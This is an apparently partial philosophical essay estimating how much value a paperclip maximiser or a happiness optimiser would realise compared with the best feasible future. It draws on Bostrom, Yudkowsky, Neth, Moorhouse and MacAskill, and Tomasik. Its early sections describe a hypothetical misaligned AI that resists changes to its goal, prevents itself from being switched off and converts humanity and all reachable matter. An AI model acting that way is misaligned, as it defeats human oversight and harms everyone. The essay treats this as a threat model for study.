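# How much value a single-objective optimiser would realise compared with a good future

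## What is being compared, and how can the share of value be measured?

A paperclip maximiser is a hypothetical artificial intelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Philosophers and AI researchers use it as the standard example of a narrow optimiser, a powerful system that steers the world towards a goal covering none or only some of the things that make a future good. Most discussions of the example end with the death of humanity, but one can also ask how much value the resulting future would contain compared with what people could have achieved if things had gone exceptionally well. The answer may change if the goal is happiness or a slightly faulty description of everything people care about. To compare these futures, one needs to know what kind of goal the system has and have a scale for assigning numbers to whole futures.

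### Where the paperclips came from

The first academic paper to use the paperclip example was *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003). Bostrom argued that a superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, need not have humanlike motives. Its sole goal could be completely arbitrary, such as making paperclips, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. He suggested that well-meaning programmers might create such a machine by making a big mistake in designing its goal system. The machine would then convert first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

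Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, mentioned paperclips in a March 2003 message to the Extropians mailing list, a few months before Bostrom's paper came out. Bostrom may well have written the paper by then, so it is hard to tell who used the example first. On the discussion site LessWrong, editors of the entry about the idea first credited Bostrom, then conversations between the two men, and finally Yudkowsky alone.

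Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, an encyclopedia entry written mainly by Yudkowsky, later gave an exact definition. A utility function gives every outcome a number, and a maximiser picks the action with the highest expected number. The paperclip maximiser's utility function adds up the seconds for which each paperclip exists, across the whole history of the universe. A clip that lasts twice as long counts double, and more paperclips are always better. The machine only has to prefer, among the actions whose consequences it has evaluated, the one it expects to produce the most paperclips.

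The paperclip example illustrates two ideas, according to the Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*. The first is the orthogonality thesis, which states that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, however stupid the goal looks to us. The second is instrumental convergence, which means that very different goals lead to the same means, such as controlling matter and energy and preventing oneself from being switched off. People would die as a side effect of making paperclips, because their bodies and everything they live on contain usable atoms. Paperclips suit the example because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because the word carries no emotional load, unlike curing cancer or winning wars.

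Many readers took the paperclip example to mean that someone asks a machine for paperclips and gets exactly what they asked for. Specialists call this a failure of outer alignment, in which the designers specify the wrong goal. Yudkowsky has since stated that he meant a failure of inner alignment, in which the designers aim at one goal and the machine's internal processes settle on another that seems arbitrary to humans. He therefore came to prefer "squiggles", tiny molecular shapes with no meaning for anyone. Nobody would ask for squiggles, so readers are less likely to mistake the example for a failure of outer alignment. It is also reasonable to guess that the objects would be tiny, because a maximiser that scores one point per object gets the most points by making each object as small as the goal allows. The outer alignment reading does fit Bostrom's version, which began with a programmers'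 mistake about the goal.

The value of the outcome does not depend on how the optimiser came to have its goal. A universe of squiggles is worth the same whether somebody requested it or it arose by accident. The goal's origin affects how likely such a universe is, but that is a separate question.

### One utility function, three kinds of goal

A machine with a single utility function need not have a narrow goal. Decision theorists have shown that any agent whose preferences obey certain consistency axioms behaves as if it maximises some utility function. As Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization*, the axioms do not restrict the function's form, so it may depend on one feature of the world or on a million. Neth calls a function broad if it depends on many features and narrow if it depends on only a few.

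True utility is the broadest function considered here. It measures how good each state of the world really is, and it can include fairness, justice, variety and whatever else matters, with the correct trade-offs between them. A system that maximised true utility would have exactly one utility function without being narrow. Nobody can write true utility down, so designers have to use a proxy, which is the objective that the system actually optimises in its place. How narrow the proxy is depends on which attributes it tracks, where an attribute is a feature of the world that true utility depends on.

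A goal may have nothing to do with human goods. Paperclips and squiggles are the pure cases, and Arbital uses "paperclip" as a technical term for any configuration of matter that we would see as worthless even from a very cosmopolitan perspective, one open to strange beings and ways of living. The goal can also be a task. A machine built to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might convert all available mass into computer hardware.

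A goal may instead be a single human good, usually happiness. Such an optimiser produces enormous quantities of something that matters, so the question is how much value is lost because everything else is missing. Some goals seem to be of this kind but, judged by their results, belong with the paperclip maximiser's. The Alignment Forum entry includes a machine that eliminates cancer by vaporising all humans, which leaves nobody to benefit. Another machine in the entry pursues smiles, as a proxy for happiness, by tiling the galaxy with tiny smiling faces that make nobody happy.

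Finally, a goal may be nearly right, covering most of what matters but leaving something out or giving it the wrong weight. Neth distinguishes subset proxies, which track only some of the attributes that true utility depends on, from proxies with wrong weights, which track all of them but trade them off badly. For example, true utility may be αx + βy, but the designers have no idea what α and β are and settle for x + y. Neth also describes correlated proxies, where people care about x but optimise y because the two usually go together. The smiles are a correlated proxy, and they show how a sensible-looking proxy can turn into an unrelated goal once a powerful system pursues it. Nearly right goals can be hard to recognise as faulty. Bostrom warned in 2003 of a "false utopia", which we might now judge desirable although it has irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing.

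Some writers use "paperclip maximiser" loosely for all of these systems. A commenter on Arbital's entry defends this usage, arguing that any goal not very close to human preferences would lead to a world as worthless as one full of paperclips. Yudkowsky has argued for something similar under the name of the fragility of value, the claim that losing or distorting one part of what matters can lose most of the value of the future. The commenter's claim may be true, but it needs an argument, and using the term loosely assumes it without one.

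### A scale from extinction to the best feasible future

The most careful scale available for measuring a future's share of value comes from *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay on how hard it would be for humanity to reach a future close to the best it could achieve. Moorhouse and MacAskill assign a value of 0 to extinction, in which the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it. They assign a value of 1 to a best feasible future, which is what humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well. They place this future at the 99.99th percentile of a well-informed probability distribution over all the ways the future could go, so there is a one in ten thousand chance of a future worth more than 1. A future worth more than 0.5 is "mostly great", and one worth more than 0.9 is "near-best", or a eutopia.

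The share of value of any other future is its position on this scale. A future F has a share of value p if a guarantee of F is exactly as good as a gamble that yields the best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise, because the gamble is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. For example, a future worth 0.1 is exactly as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future with a 90% chance of extinction.

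The same number comes out of any utility function u that represents the moral view in question:

share of F = (u(F) − u(extinction)) / (u(best feasible) − u(extinction))

If extinction scores 20, F scores 30 and the best feasible future scores 120, the share is 10/100, or 0.1. Multiplying every score by 7 and adding 3 makes it 70/700, which is still 0.1. This invariance matters because utility functions are normally unique only up to such changes of unit and starting point.

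Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that only a narrow range of futures achieve most of the available value. If so, then on this definition one should prefer a 60–40 gamble between eutopia and extinction to a guarantee of any one of many futures that would be wonderful in absolute terms. Many people will find this odd, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that it is not intuitively obvious. The preference for the gamble doesn't follow from the scale alone. Someone who thinks the guarantee is better holds a moral view on which that wonderful future is worth more than about 0.6 on the scale.

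Their main illustration is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms no one else, with no war and very little animal suffering. They give it and three other futures illustrative values on three moral views:

| Future | Value has no bounds | Value has an upper and a lower bound | Value has an upper bound only |
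|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

These numbers are stipulated, not estimated, but they show how much the share can depend on the choice of moral view. The low figure comes from a linear view, on which achievable value grows in proportion to the resources used, so a civilisation around one star is worth little compared with one that fills the reachable universe. The high figures come from bounded views, on which value approaches an upper limit.

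A future can therefore be good even if its share of the possible value is tiny. The common-sense utopia contains the same hundred billion happy people in every column of the table, and it is always better than extinction. A share of 0.0001 means that something ten thousand times as good was possible. A system that would "lose 99.99% of the value of the future" may still produce a small utopia, although the phrase suggests a wasteland.

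Shares can also be negative, because extinction is the zero point and some outcomes are worse. Gambles give these numbers a meaning too. A gamble between the best feasible future, with probability p, and a future worth −v is exactly as good as certain extinction when p = v/(1 + v). That probability is 50% for a future worth −1 and about 99.99% for one worth −10,000. Vast suffering could make a future's value negative, but so could less obvious features. On critical-level views in population ethics, lives add value only to the extent that their wellbeing exceeds some positive threshold. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that, on these views, a future of happy but very short-lived beings might have negative value.

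Shares compare futures within one moral view, so averaging them across views takes a separate argument. With equal credence in each of the three views, the common-sense utopia averages (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.53. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that this is much less neutral than it looks, because it assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on all three views. Their example is that around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the affectable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On an unbounded view, this made the best feasible future vastly better. If that future is still rescaled to 1, everything of a fixed size shrinks to less than a billionth of its former share, and the unbounded view loses nearly all its influence on choices about such things. It seems absurd that a view should count for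 less because more turns out to be at stake.

### Two measures of loss

A share measures what a system achieves. One can also measure what it costs, and here the baseline matters. Neth defines two quantities. Write S for the set of states that are feasible with the available resources, s₀ for the state the world starts in, and s\* for the state that maximises the proxy. Then:

ideal proxy loss = (highest u(s) for any s in S) − u(s\*)

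actual proxy loss = u(s₀) − u(s\*)

Ideal proxy loss compares the proxy's result with the best achievable result. Actual proxy loss compares it with the status quo.

An example of Neth's illustrates the difference. Suppose only two attributes matter, happiness x and beauty y, and true utility is x + y. Neither can fall below 0, and resources limit the world to states where 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state divides resources evenly, with x and y both about 3.32 and true utility about 6.64. A system that maximises x alone, perhaps because beauty is hard to measure, drives y down to 0 and x up to about 4.25, which is then also the true utility. The ideal proxy loss is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. The actual loss depends on the starting point. From x = y = 3, with true utility 6, the system destroys about 1.75 units of value. From x = y = 2, with true utility 4, the actual loss is about −0.25, meaning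 that the system slightly increases true utility.

The status quo is a feasible state, so actual loss can never exceed ideal loss, and it can be far smaller. If the ideal future is worth 1, the future without the optimiser would be worth 0.0001, and the optimiser would deliver 0.01, then the optimiser loses 99% of the ideal value but makes the future a hundred times better than it would otherwise have been. Arguments about narrow optimisers often switch between these two comparisons without saying so.

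On the 0-to-1 scale, ideal proxy loss is only roughly 1 minus the share of value, because Neth's benchmark is the best feasible state, which may lie above the 99.99th percentile. If discovering and maximising true utility would reduce utility by c, the effort is worthwhile only when c is no greater than the ideal loss. Neth's definitions assume that a single state maximises the proxy. If several states do, he suggests a worst-case analysis that uses the one with the lowest true utility.

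### Moral views that resist the numbers

Measuring the share of value requires a moral view that can rank gambles consistently. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider only views that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions under which a ranking of gambles yields a utility function. The axioms are completeness (of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good), transitivity (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), continuity and independence.

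Each condition has opponents. Someone who thinks that a future rich in knowledge and a future rich in love are incomparable rejects completeness, and could at most give a future a range of shares. Continuity fails if no chance of a wonderful future, however high, can justify any risk of a single life of torture, because then no probability makes the gamble exactly as good as extinction. Views that give extra weight to the worst case in a gamble violate independence. Some philosophers give up transitivity to avoid puzzles in population ethics.

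The scale cannot accommodate strict negative utilitarianism, on which only suffering counts, even though that view may satisfy every axiom. Extinction contains no human suffering, so on this view no human future can be better. The formula divides by the difference in value between the best feasible future and extinction, which is therefore zero or negative.

Non-consequentialists, who think that the rightness of an act depends on more than its results, can still use the numbers, because a view may rank all outcomes and also forbid some ways of bringing about the best one. People who accept only a ranking of states, without quantities, can still judge whether optimising a proxy leaves the world worse than it was at the start, which is one of the comparisons that matter. Neth observes that this judgement needs only an order of better and worse, and that the order need not be complete.

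## What would a universe turned into paperclips be worth?

The paperclips are worthless by definition, so any value in such a universe must come from the machine that makes them or from the work it does before finishing the last one.

DataPacRat's *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?*, a discussion on LessWrong, asks readers to choose between two futures. In the first, all life in the solar system, and presumably in the universe, dies except for a sapient AI that makes paperclips. In the second, the AI dies too. Readers who prefer the first future are then asked to compare the AI with a single bacterium, a self-sustaining population of trilobites, a population of australopithecines, and so on until they find something of equal value. If no life arises later, the second future is the zero point of the scale, so choosing between the two means deciding whether the paperclip universe has a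 positive, negative or zero share of value.

The participants gave all three answers. One chose the AI because paperclips are a human invention and might serve as a memorial to humanity until the heat death of the universe. They stopped preferring the AI somewhere between the trilobites and the australopithecines. Another was tempted by the empty universe, partly because the AI might destroy beautiful rock formations, but wasn't sure that beauty matters when nobody sees it. Many of the others argued about the AI instead of the paperclips.

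### What the machine does besides making paperclips

A maximiser would do whatever science it needed to build efficient technology for colonising galaxies, as Arbital points out. It would also have to plan logistics, guard against accidents and rivals, and predict how other agents would behave, at least while people could still switch it off. All of this takes computing, and any thoughts, discoveries or experiences would occur in that computing.

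Arun, in *Let's make paperclips!*, suspects that a world committed to making paperclips would be "surprisingly rich". This is plausible in some respects, because a machine with far more computing power than humanity has ever had would solve harder problems than we have, and a history of its work might be more interesting to read than most human history. But a commenter on *The Last Paperclip*, a story posted on LessWrong, argues that such a universe could be interesting to read about without being interesting from within, since the maximiser is unlikely to experience emotions.

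It is also unclear how long the interesting part would last. Humans get bored, so they seek novelty for its own sake. Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* argues that this kind of boredom is a quirk of human evolution, and that most possible maximisers would explore only as much as is efficient, then repeat the best method they found.

The maximiser's goal supports this prediction. It would keep a tonne of matter as computing hardware only if that hardware led to at least a tonne of extra paperclips elsewhere. Suppose a billion tonnes of matter remain to be converted and more research would raise the yield by one part in a million. The research would add a thousand tonnes of clips, which would justify keeping up to a thousand tonnes of hardware. When only a million tonnes remain, the same improvement would justify keeping only one tonne. The maximiser would therefore do less research as it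 ran out of matter to convert, and would eventually turn the hardware into clips too, except for the unknown amount it needed to maintain and defend them.

Some people expect the machine to turn into something better. One participant in DataPacRat's discussion imagined a maximiser spread across space, whose parts need some independence because messages between them take so long. Over eons, copying errors would change the parts' goals, and something like persons might evolve. Similarly, the commenter on *The Last Paperclip* who expected "a new cycle of life" imagined the last probes turning one another into paperclips, with natural selection favouring those that put survival first. The standard reply is that digital data need not mutate. Backups and error-correcting codes can preserve a goal almost indefinitely with few resources, and a maximiser has every reason to use them, because losing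 its goal would mean fewer paperclips. Hard drives already devote much of their capacity to error correction, and the genetic code has some built in as well. Drift is therefore possible only if the maximiser fails to protect its goal carefully, so it adds little to the expected value of the paperclip universe.

### How the main theories of value apply

Under hedonism, only pleasure and pain matter, so the value of a paperclip universe depends on whether any process in the machine feels either. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, an essay from the effective altruism community, warns against assuming that none would. A civilisation of conscious paperclip makers who enjoy their work is logically possible. A wish for a luxury wristwatch seems no worthier in itself than a wish for a paperclip, but fulfilling it can still give someone satisfaction.

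The essay also argues that consciousness is probably not rare. Many people believe that octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor with humans was a flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If so, consciousness has evolved more than once, in brains that share very little structure. Most theories also explain consciousness by how a system processes information, which a machine could imitate. In global workspace theory, for example, many unconscious processes work in parallel and compete for attention, and an experience occurs when the winning result is sent to the whole system.

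This evidence is weaker for a paperclip maximiser than for machines in general. Octopuses and humans both evolved with bodies to protect and learned from reward and injury, and the essay predicts similar pressures on AIs that face the same constraints as animals. A system that designs factories by calculation may not face those constraints. *Value is Fragile* describes an optimiser that makes genuine discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't quite know whether such an optimiser is possible. Even if it isn't, the value of the outcome to a hedonist would depend on which design makes the most paperclips, since a single planner might have far less feeling than trillions of sentient workers.

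According to desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that someone gets what they want. A maximiser that has turned everything within reach into paperclips has got what it wanted on a scale no human ever will. According to the essay on unaligned AIs, whether the agent is conscious should hardly matter under preference utilitarianism, which aims to satisfy as many preferences as possible.

The number of paperclips can't determine how much this satisfaction should count, because the unit of a utility function is arbitrary. One could instead count agents, and give a fully satisfied maximiser the same weight as a fully satisfied person. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites Bostrom's estimate that a single star might support 10²⁵ minds. On that estimate, one satisfied maximiser is worth 10⁻²⁵ of what a single star could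 offer. The figure would be much higher if the maximiser ran as a vast number of copies and each copy counted separately. A desire theorist therefore needs a rule for counting agents before the theory can give an answer.

The maximiser's desires may also go unfulfilled. One participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested that it might want to convert parts of the multiverse it cannot reach. If frustrated desires have negative value, a machine that can never have enough paperclips could be worse off than if it had never existed.

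Another participant thought that the maximiser's life was not worth living, whatever the maximiser itself thought, and compared the maximiser to a cow that wants to be eaten. A critic replied that this was like refusing to buy a friend strawberry ice cream because you prefer chocolate. The participant answered that a friend asking for cocaine would be a better comparison. But cocaine harms the friend, and it is hard to see how paperclips harm an agent that wants nothing else. Someone who still refuses to count the maximiser's satisfaction has given up the simple desire theory for one on which the value of satisfying a desire depends on what the desire is for.

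Objective-list theories name several things that make a life good whether or not anyone wants or enjoys them, typically knowledge, achievement and friendship. The maximiser has no friendships, but it may know more physics than humanity ever will. One test of whether knowledge counts if nobody enjoys it, from the LessWrong discussion, compares two lifeless planets that look exactly alike. One has replicas of every museum and library on Earth buried where nobody will ever find them. One participant would choose that planet if the choice were free but wouldn't pay five dollars for it. Another saw no difference in value. The maximiser's case is somewhat better because it uses what it has learned, whereas nobody reads the buried books. People who think that knowledge requires awareness will regard the two cases as the same.

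If knowledge does count without awareness, the paperclip universe could have a surprisingly high share of the value of the best feasible future. Suppose, for illustration, that knowledge makes up a tenth of that value and that the values of different goods add up. A maximiser that discovered half of everything worth knowing would then have a share of 0.05. The share can be this high because a theory needs only one copy, which leaves almost all matter free to be turned into paperclips. Half is probably generous, though, because the maximiser has no reason to study anything that doesn't help it make paperclips. The assumption that values add up is also doubtful, since knowledge may be worth much less in a universe without any of the other goods.

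Perfectionism values excellence, such as scientific, technical or philosophical achievement. One participant chose the AI because it would have to solve many difficult problems in physics and logistics, which the participant would like a descendant of humanity to do. Perfectionists can disagree about whether an achievement needs a worthwhile goal. Covering galaxies with paperclips is extraordinarily difficult, so if difficulty is enough, it may be one of the greatest achievements possible. If the goal has to be worth pursuing, the maximiser resembles someone who spends a lifetime counting blades of grass. Another form of perfectionism holds that the good consists in developing human nature, in which case none of the machine's achievements count.

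A participant who listed all four kinds of theory argued that anyone who gives some weight to each should think the maximiser's existence better than nothing, but far worse than the best use of the same resources. This argument averages over theories, so it has the problem of common units described earlier. The participant also set aside the maximiser's effects on other life, which might be the largest part of the total.

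### How the total could be negative

If a machine can contain pleasure, it can also contain pain. Sotala and Gloor discuss what Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, calls suffering subroutines, which are parts of a larger system that suffer while doing its work. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, and it may be the simplest way to do so. A superintelligence might therefore make its worker robots or software agents capable of pain if that were the most efficient way to control them. Humans evolved to feel empathy, which gives them some reason to limit the suffering they cause, but a machine that controls everything has no comparable reason.

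Sotala and Gloor give a reason to doubt that the workers would also feel pleasure, based on a hypothesis of the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson. She suggested that negative emotions trigger specific responses, as fear makes an animal flee, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which build skills, friendships and other resources for later. A central planner that supplies its workers with everything they need might want the specific responses but have little use for workers who build up their own resources. The workers could then feel bad when something goes wrong and almost never feel good. This is speculative, since it applies a hypothesis about human emotions to machines that need not resemble humans.

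Tomasik gives a more concrete example in Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013). A superintelligence that wants to understand string theory better might create many research teams, which work in parallel and compete for computing power by producing good results. A discovery would bring a reward, and news of it would spread through the team and encourage more of the same work. Such teams might be enough like agents to deserve moral concern. Their rewards could be extra pleasure in an already pleasant life, or brief relief from constant discomfort. If both designs work about equally well, a paperclip maximiser has no reason to prefer the pleasant one.

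Alice objects that all the subroutines of one machine serve the same goal, so competition between them would waste energy. She also suggests that better mathematics might replace many small agents with an exact solution. Tomasik replies that useful systems that broadcast information to all their parts need not be competitive, and that building space colonies would still take supervisors and workers of some kind. He concedes that robots built for a task would probably want to do it, and might feel only mild unpleasantness when their efforts are wasted. Carl Shulman, who introduced Tomasik to the idea, commented on the dialogue that subroutines can be happy too, so sentient subroutines don't by themselves make the future worse.

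The amount of suffering also depends on how simple a process can be and still suffer. The simpler it can be, the more suffering an indifferent machine is likely to create by accident. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposes four necessary conditions for suffering: the system is conscious, it recognises the suffering as its own, the experience feels bad, and the system cannot doubt that it feels bad. Few subroutines might meet all four. Tomasik regards the list as too strict, since someone in pain may be too overwhelmed to think of the pain as theirs. In *What Are Suffering Subroutines?* he says he sees no sharp boundary between humans and simpler subroutines, only differences in complexity. But one might reasonably give very simple processes very little weight, so their number alone doesn't determine how bad the total is.

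The maximiser might also simulate minds on purpose. Bostrom calls the moral harm that can occur inside a machine's own computations "mind crime". Sotala and Gloor describe his example of an AI that creates conscious simulations of people, studies them in various situations and then destroys them. They add that an AI might simulate the evolution of life on Earth to estimate how likely it is to meet other civilisations, and so repeat the suffering of wild animals. It could also threaten to mistreat simulated minds to blackmail agents who care about them. Arbital's entry on mindcrime adds that, even if the most efficient design for some subprocess is conscious, whether it suffers is a separate question.

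Shulman argues that the future is unlikely to contain more suffering than happiness, because even a weak preference for happiness would lead some civilisations to build devices that produce as much pleasure as possible, and these could outweigh everything else. Sotala and Gloor note that this argument fails if a single uncompassionate power prevents anyone from building such devices. A successful paperclip maximiser would be such a power, but it would also have no desire to create suffering for its own sake, so whether the total is positive or negative depends on side effects that nobody chose for their moral value. Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) leaves open whether uncontrolled AI would produce more suffering than controlled AI.

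Finally, a maximiser that spreads through space would stop other civilisations from developing. Several participants in the LessWrong discussion preferred the empty universe for this reason, since life might arise again there. One of them would choose the maximiser instead if life could never arise naturally again, because it might make a mistake that produces something worthwhile. Another thought that later life might add little value, because it might never appear, might destroy itself or lose its values, or might survive with values little better than the maximiser's. Nobody had a good estimate of these chances. Some proposed comparing the maximiser with a permanently sterile universe, which avoids the need for an estimate but leaves out what may be the maximiser's greatest harm.

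### An estimate of the share

On a linear view one can estimate the share by dividing the universe's resources among their uses. Let f be the fraction of resources that goes to a use and e its value-efficiency, the value it produces per unit of resources relative to the best possible use. Then:

share = f₁e₁ + f₂e₂ + f₃e₃ + …

The formula assumes that the best feasible future uses about the same resources at an efficiency close to 1. If its efficiency were 0.5, every share would double. Efficiency can also be negative when a use of resources produces suffering.

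Suppose that 99% of resources become paperclips and other things without value, and the other 1% goes to running minds whose value-efficiency is 1%. The share is then 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. These inputs, like all those below, are illustrative.

In the first reply to *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a critic argues that the efficiency would be low because minds created for economic work would produce far less value than minds created to live good lives. The critic expects that only a tiny fraction of available computation will go to optimising production, that a smaller fraction of this will matter morally, and that even this part will have much lower value than computation designed to be valuable. If each of these three factors is 1%, the efficiency is one in a million. The critic also expects other agents to create good lives deliberately, but a paperclip maximiser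 never would, so any value in its universe would be a byproduct of production.

The fraction of resources has to be an average over the whole future. Suppose minds use 10% of resources during the first thousandth of the machine's history, while it is still doing research, and 0.001% once production is routine. The average is 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.00001 × 0.999, or about 0.011%. The table shows the share under this and other assumptions.

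| Assumption | Resources running minds | Value-efficiency | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing feels anything, and only feeling matters | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Starting case | 1% | 1% | 0.0001 |
| Computing nearly stops once production is routine | 0.011% | 1% | 0.0000011 |
| Much computing continues, and the minds are fairly happy | 10% | 10% | 0.01 |
| The minds suffer | 1% | −1% | −0.0001 |
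| Much computing continues, and the minds suffer badly | 10% | −10% | −0.01 |

The two main unknowns are whether the machine's processes feel anything and how much computing continues after the research ends. If there is only a 20% chance that the minds in the starting case are sentient, the expected share is 0.00002. If they are as likely to suffer as to be happy, and to the same degree, the expected share is 0 however much computing there is. To reach even 0.1, the machine would need to devote about a third of all resources to minds about a third as good as the best possible ones, which a paperclip maximiser would have no obvious reason to do.

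The loss of other civilisations lowers the total. Suppose there is a 10% chance that another civilisation would otherwise have achieved 1% of the value of the best feasible future. Preventing this reduces the expected value by 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001. That is ten times the value of the minds in the starting case, so the total falls to −0.0009.

As with the common-sense utopia, a tiny share can still be an enormous amount of good or harm. If one star can support 10²⁵ minds, 0.0001 of its potential is 10²¹ minds, more than a hundred billion times the number of people alive today. If those minds lived in misery, their suffering would vastly exceed all the suffering in Earth's history, even though the future would be worth only slightly less than 0 on the scale.

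On a bounded view, we cannot multiply fractions in this way. The common-sense utopia, with its hundred billion people, had 0.8 of the achievable value on such views. A maximiser that created as many happy minds, with lives as rich and free, might therefore produce most of the achievable value as a byproduct. But a maximiser that designs its workers to make paperclips has no reason to give them such lives.

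## Would an optimiser for one human good, such as happiness, do better?

An optimiser for happiness would use everything it could reach to create happy minds, which a paperclip maximiser would create only by accident. The result would be an enormous amount of something almost everyone thinks good. Whether that future would be close to perfect or close to worthless depends mostly on whether anything besides happiness matters.

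### A universe built for pleasure

Human lives are an inefficient way to produce pleasure. The world's eight billion human brains run on about 20 watts each, or 1.6 × 10¹¹ watts in total. The Sun emits about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, some 2.5 quadrillion times as much. Shulman also argues in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012) that efficient computers could run minds on far less energy than animals need. A designer could give those minds just the features that produce the most pleasure. Shulman coined the word "hedonium" for computing hardware that yields the most pleasure possible per unit of energy. Nobody knows what hedonium would be like, but Moorhouse and MacAskill mention one possibility, a brief, simple experience of bliss running on a computer the size of a sugar cube, which the optimiser would copy as often as it could.

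A narrow goal causes no loss if it is the only thing worth pursuing. Suppose that hedonism is true and that a population's value is its total pleasure minus its total pain. A happiness optimiser that controls all the available resources would then put them to their best use, so its future would be worth at least 1. It could be worth more, because humanity might never want a universe of pure hedonium. If even humanity's best feasible future turned only 40% of its resources into hedonium and got very little pleasure from the rest, the optimiser's future would be worth about 2.5.

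How well a happiness optimiser would do depends as much on how we combine the value of different lives as on whether hedonism is true. Hedonism is only a theory of what makes a life go well, so someone who accepts it still needs a way to combine lives. On a critical-level view, adding a life whose total wellbeing falls below some threshold makes the world worse, so a universe of very brief, blissful lives could be worse than an empty one.

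The amount of value also depends on how intense pleasure can be. The worst pains seem to exceed the best pleasures, but Shulman attributes this to evolution, since a deadly injury reduces an animal's expected number of offspring far more than a single act of sex increases it. A designer could set pleasure to its maximum, so his default guess is that hedonium would produce as much pleasure per joule as dolorium would produce pain. A commenter objected that pleasure may be harder to create, because far more physical states are deadly than healthy. Shulman replied that evolution tied pain to damage in animals, and artificial minds need not copy this. Knutsson (2017), who wrote a reply on energy efficiency and symmetry, doesn't dispute that one could create beings that feel more pleasure and pain than humans can.

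The Center for Reducing Suffering describes a more basic doubt. On some Epicurean views, the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure, so a designer could aim at nothing better than perfect contentment. Someone who also thinks that contentment is no better than never existing would give the hedonium universe a value of 0.

Finally, the optimiser has to get hold of the resources. A happiness optimiser can expand practically as fast as a rival that cares only about expansion, because it can make hedonium later and its probes only need to carry some extra instructions. If the instructions slowed the probes by one part in a trillion, they would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind over ten billion light-years, which is trivial next to the random delays of such a journey. The disadvantage also couldn't grow indefinitely, because the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies out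 of reach of both.

### Is happiness the only thing that matters?

The best-known argument that happiness isn't all that matters comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in *The Experience Machine* (1974). He imagined a machine that could make you think and feel you were writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You would choose your experiences from a large library and, once inside, believe they were real. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in for life, and he gave three reasons. We want to do things, not just experience doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor kind. And we may want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

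Nozick then added machines to supply what was missing. A transformation machine would give you any character you liked, and a result machine would produce any result in the world that you would have produced yourself. He thought something would still be missing, perhaps living our own lives. In a later version, from 1989, he asked whether we would wish our children a very satisfying life based on deceptions they would never detect, with friends who only pretended to admire their work and a partner who was secretly unfaithful.

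Hedonium avoids part of this objection, since a moment of pure bliss need not involve any false beliefs. In other respects it is worse than the machine. The person in the tank has the experience of friendship and work, whereas the simplest hedonium might have no thoughts at all. Anyone who refuses the machine because they think we should do things and be someone has even more reason to object to hedonium.

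Yudkowsky's *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* discusses futurist Greg Stock's prediction that pills would replace the joy of scientific discovery and be much more fun than research. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible but said he would never take them. He also doesn't value discovery or art apart from people, so a screensaver that makes beautiful pictures nobody sees has no value for him. His intuition is that full value requires both a real discovery and a person who takes joy in it. He therefore thinks that turning into a "pleasure center in a vat" would waste humanity's potential.

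These examples support pluralism, the view that several things are good in themselves, over monism, the view that only one thing is. They don't show how much value a hedonium universe would lose. Pummer (2017) points out that most pluralists accept that pleasure is good in itself and deny only that nothing else is. Nozick wondered how anyone could estimate what percentage of the story happiness makes up. He concluded that it is only a small part of the interesting story, but he based this on the small role it played in his reflections. He also thought most of us would give up some happiness for a life that gets better over time instead of worse, but admitted that we might choose differently if the declining life contained vastly more happiness. If so, enough pleasure can make up for the lack of another good, and a hedonium universe would contain an enormous amount of pleasure.

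### Can we trust our reaction to the machine?

Most people refuse to plug into the experience machine. When Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tested Nozick's original scenario, 84% of participants were against plugging in, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. Hindriks and Douven found that 71% were against it in a shorter version. The argument from these refusals is better understood as an inference to the best explanation, which is that so many people care about reality because it really is valuable. The refusals don't directly imply that reality has value in itself, since most people also want wealth, and someone who doesn't want it may be making no mistake.

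Hedonists have other explanations for why people refuse to plug in. Silverstein argues that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire for reality, so the refusal is no evidence against hedonism. This is hard to reconcile with people choosing the less pleasant option, unless they have unconscious desires for which there is no independent evidence. A weaker and more plausible version is that the thought of climbing into the tank is upsetting, and people may refuse to avoid that distress, even though Nozick told them to ignore it.

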